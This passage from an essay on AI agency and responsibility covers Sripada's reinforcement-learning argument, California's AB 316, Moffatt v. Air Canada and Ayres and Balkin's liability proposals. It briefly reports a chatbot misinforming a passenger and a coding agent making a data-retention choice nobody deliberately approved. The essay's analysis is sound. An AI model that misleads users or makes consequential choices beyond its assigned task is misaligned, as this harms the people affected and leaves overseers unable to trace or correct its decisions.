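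Semler concludes that delegating a moral decision to an AI system is wrong even if the system's answers are accurate, because delegation turns what should be an action into mere behaviour. Davidson's account suggests a reply. A doctor who follows a program's advice about which patient to treat first is following that advice intentionally, and treating the patient is the same action under another description. Semler's objection has more force if the program itself assigns hospital beds while the doctor is asleep.

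Sripada allows that AI systems may be agents but argues, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, that they can't be responsible. The paper's example is a reinforcement learner that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It may take the grapes by accident or because it doesn't know where the cheese is, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently, because the reward determines what counts as success. Learning can't change the reward either, because learning is getting better at obtaining it. Sripada concludes that a system whose reward favours something wicked isn't truly responsible for the wicked things it does. Adding a higher-level reward for choosing among lower ones doesn't solve the problem, because the system can't change that reward either.

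Sripada thinks that humans may be reinforcement learners too, in which case we aren't truly responsible for anything. Many people will doubt the argument for this reason, because we often blame a cruel man precisely for what he cares about. The argument also applies less directly to present AI systems than it might seem. After training, a model may pursue something other than its training reward, so the reward doesn't strictly determine what it can choose. Still, the developers chose the reward and can change it, which is a good reason to question them first.

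### Liability without intentions

Whether a program is an agent can matter legally. In Davidson's example, Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, but Jones has not shot Clifford himself, because Smith, another agent, did the shooting. A company whose program has caused harm might want to claim that the program, like Smith, was the agent that did it.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI in almost the same words as the OECD, so it applies to a recommender or a chatbot as well as to an AI agent. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

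Legislators could write this rule without deciding whether any program acts autonomously. People can accept it whether they think programs are full intentional agents or elaborate thermostats. Singapore takes a similar position. Its framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

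A Canadian tribunal dealt with the same argument in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey. The airline suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and whether the chatbot meant to mislead anyone was irrelevant.

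Negligence generally works this way, because it concerns how much care someone took. Other parts of the law do depend on a state of mind. To win a defamation case in the United States, a politician normally has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. If a chatbot invents a bribery scandal, perhaps nobody at the company knew the story existed, and the chatbot may not know anything.

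In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin say they think current AI programs lack human-like intentions, and they worry that this could let companies escape liability wherever the law requires an intention. They propose judging the programs by objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability without fault. In practice, the duty falls on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program.

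For defamation, Ayres and Balkin argue that the strict requirement exists to protect people who might otherwise be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear, so they compare a defamatory chatbot to a defective product rather than to a careless journalist. But the company may be afraid even if its program isn't, and it might respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. Their approach can allow for this if courts ask only for reasonable precautions, but somebody then has to decide which precautions are reasonable.

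Ayres and Balkin use the word "agent" in close to its ordinary legal sense, someone who acts for somebody else. A human agent can have intentions, which the law sometimes attributes to the agent's employer. A program may have no intentions to attribute, so Ayres and Balkin need a standard that works without them. If researchers one day showed that a program did intend to deceive, the company would still be liable under the same standard.

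Rules of this kind help less in deciding *which* person should answer for the harm. *(No) Separation of Concerns* describes a coding agent that adds a feature to a program and also sets how long the feature will keep people's personal data. A developer approves the whole change, perhaps without noticing that choice, so nobody may have made it deliberately. If the data later leak, a court can hold the company liable without finding anyone who decided to keep them. To make such choices easier to trace, the paper recommends that software teams specify which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep changes small enough to review, and record who approved what.
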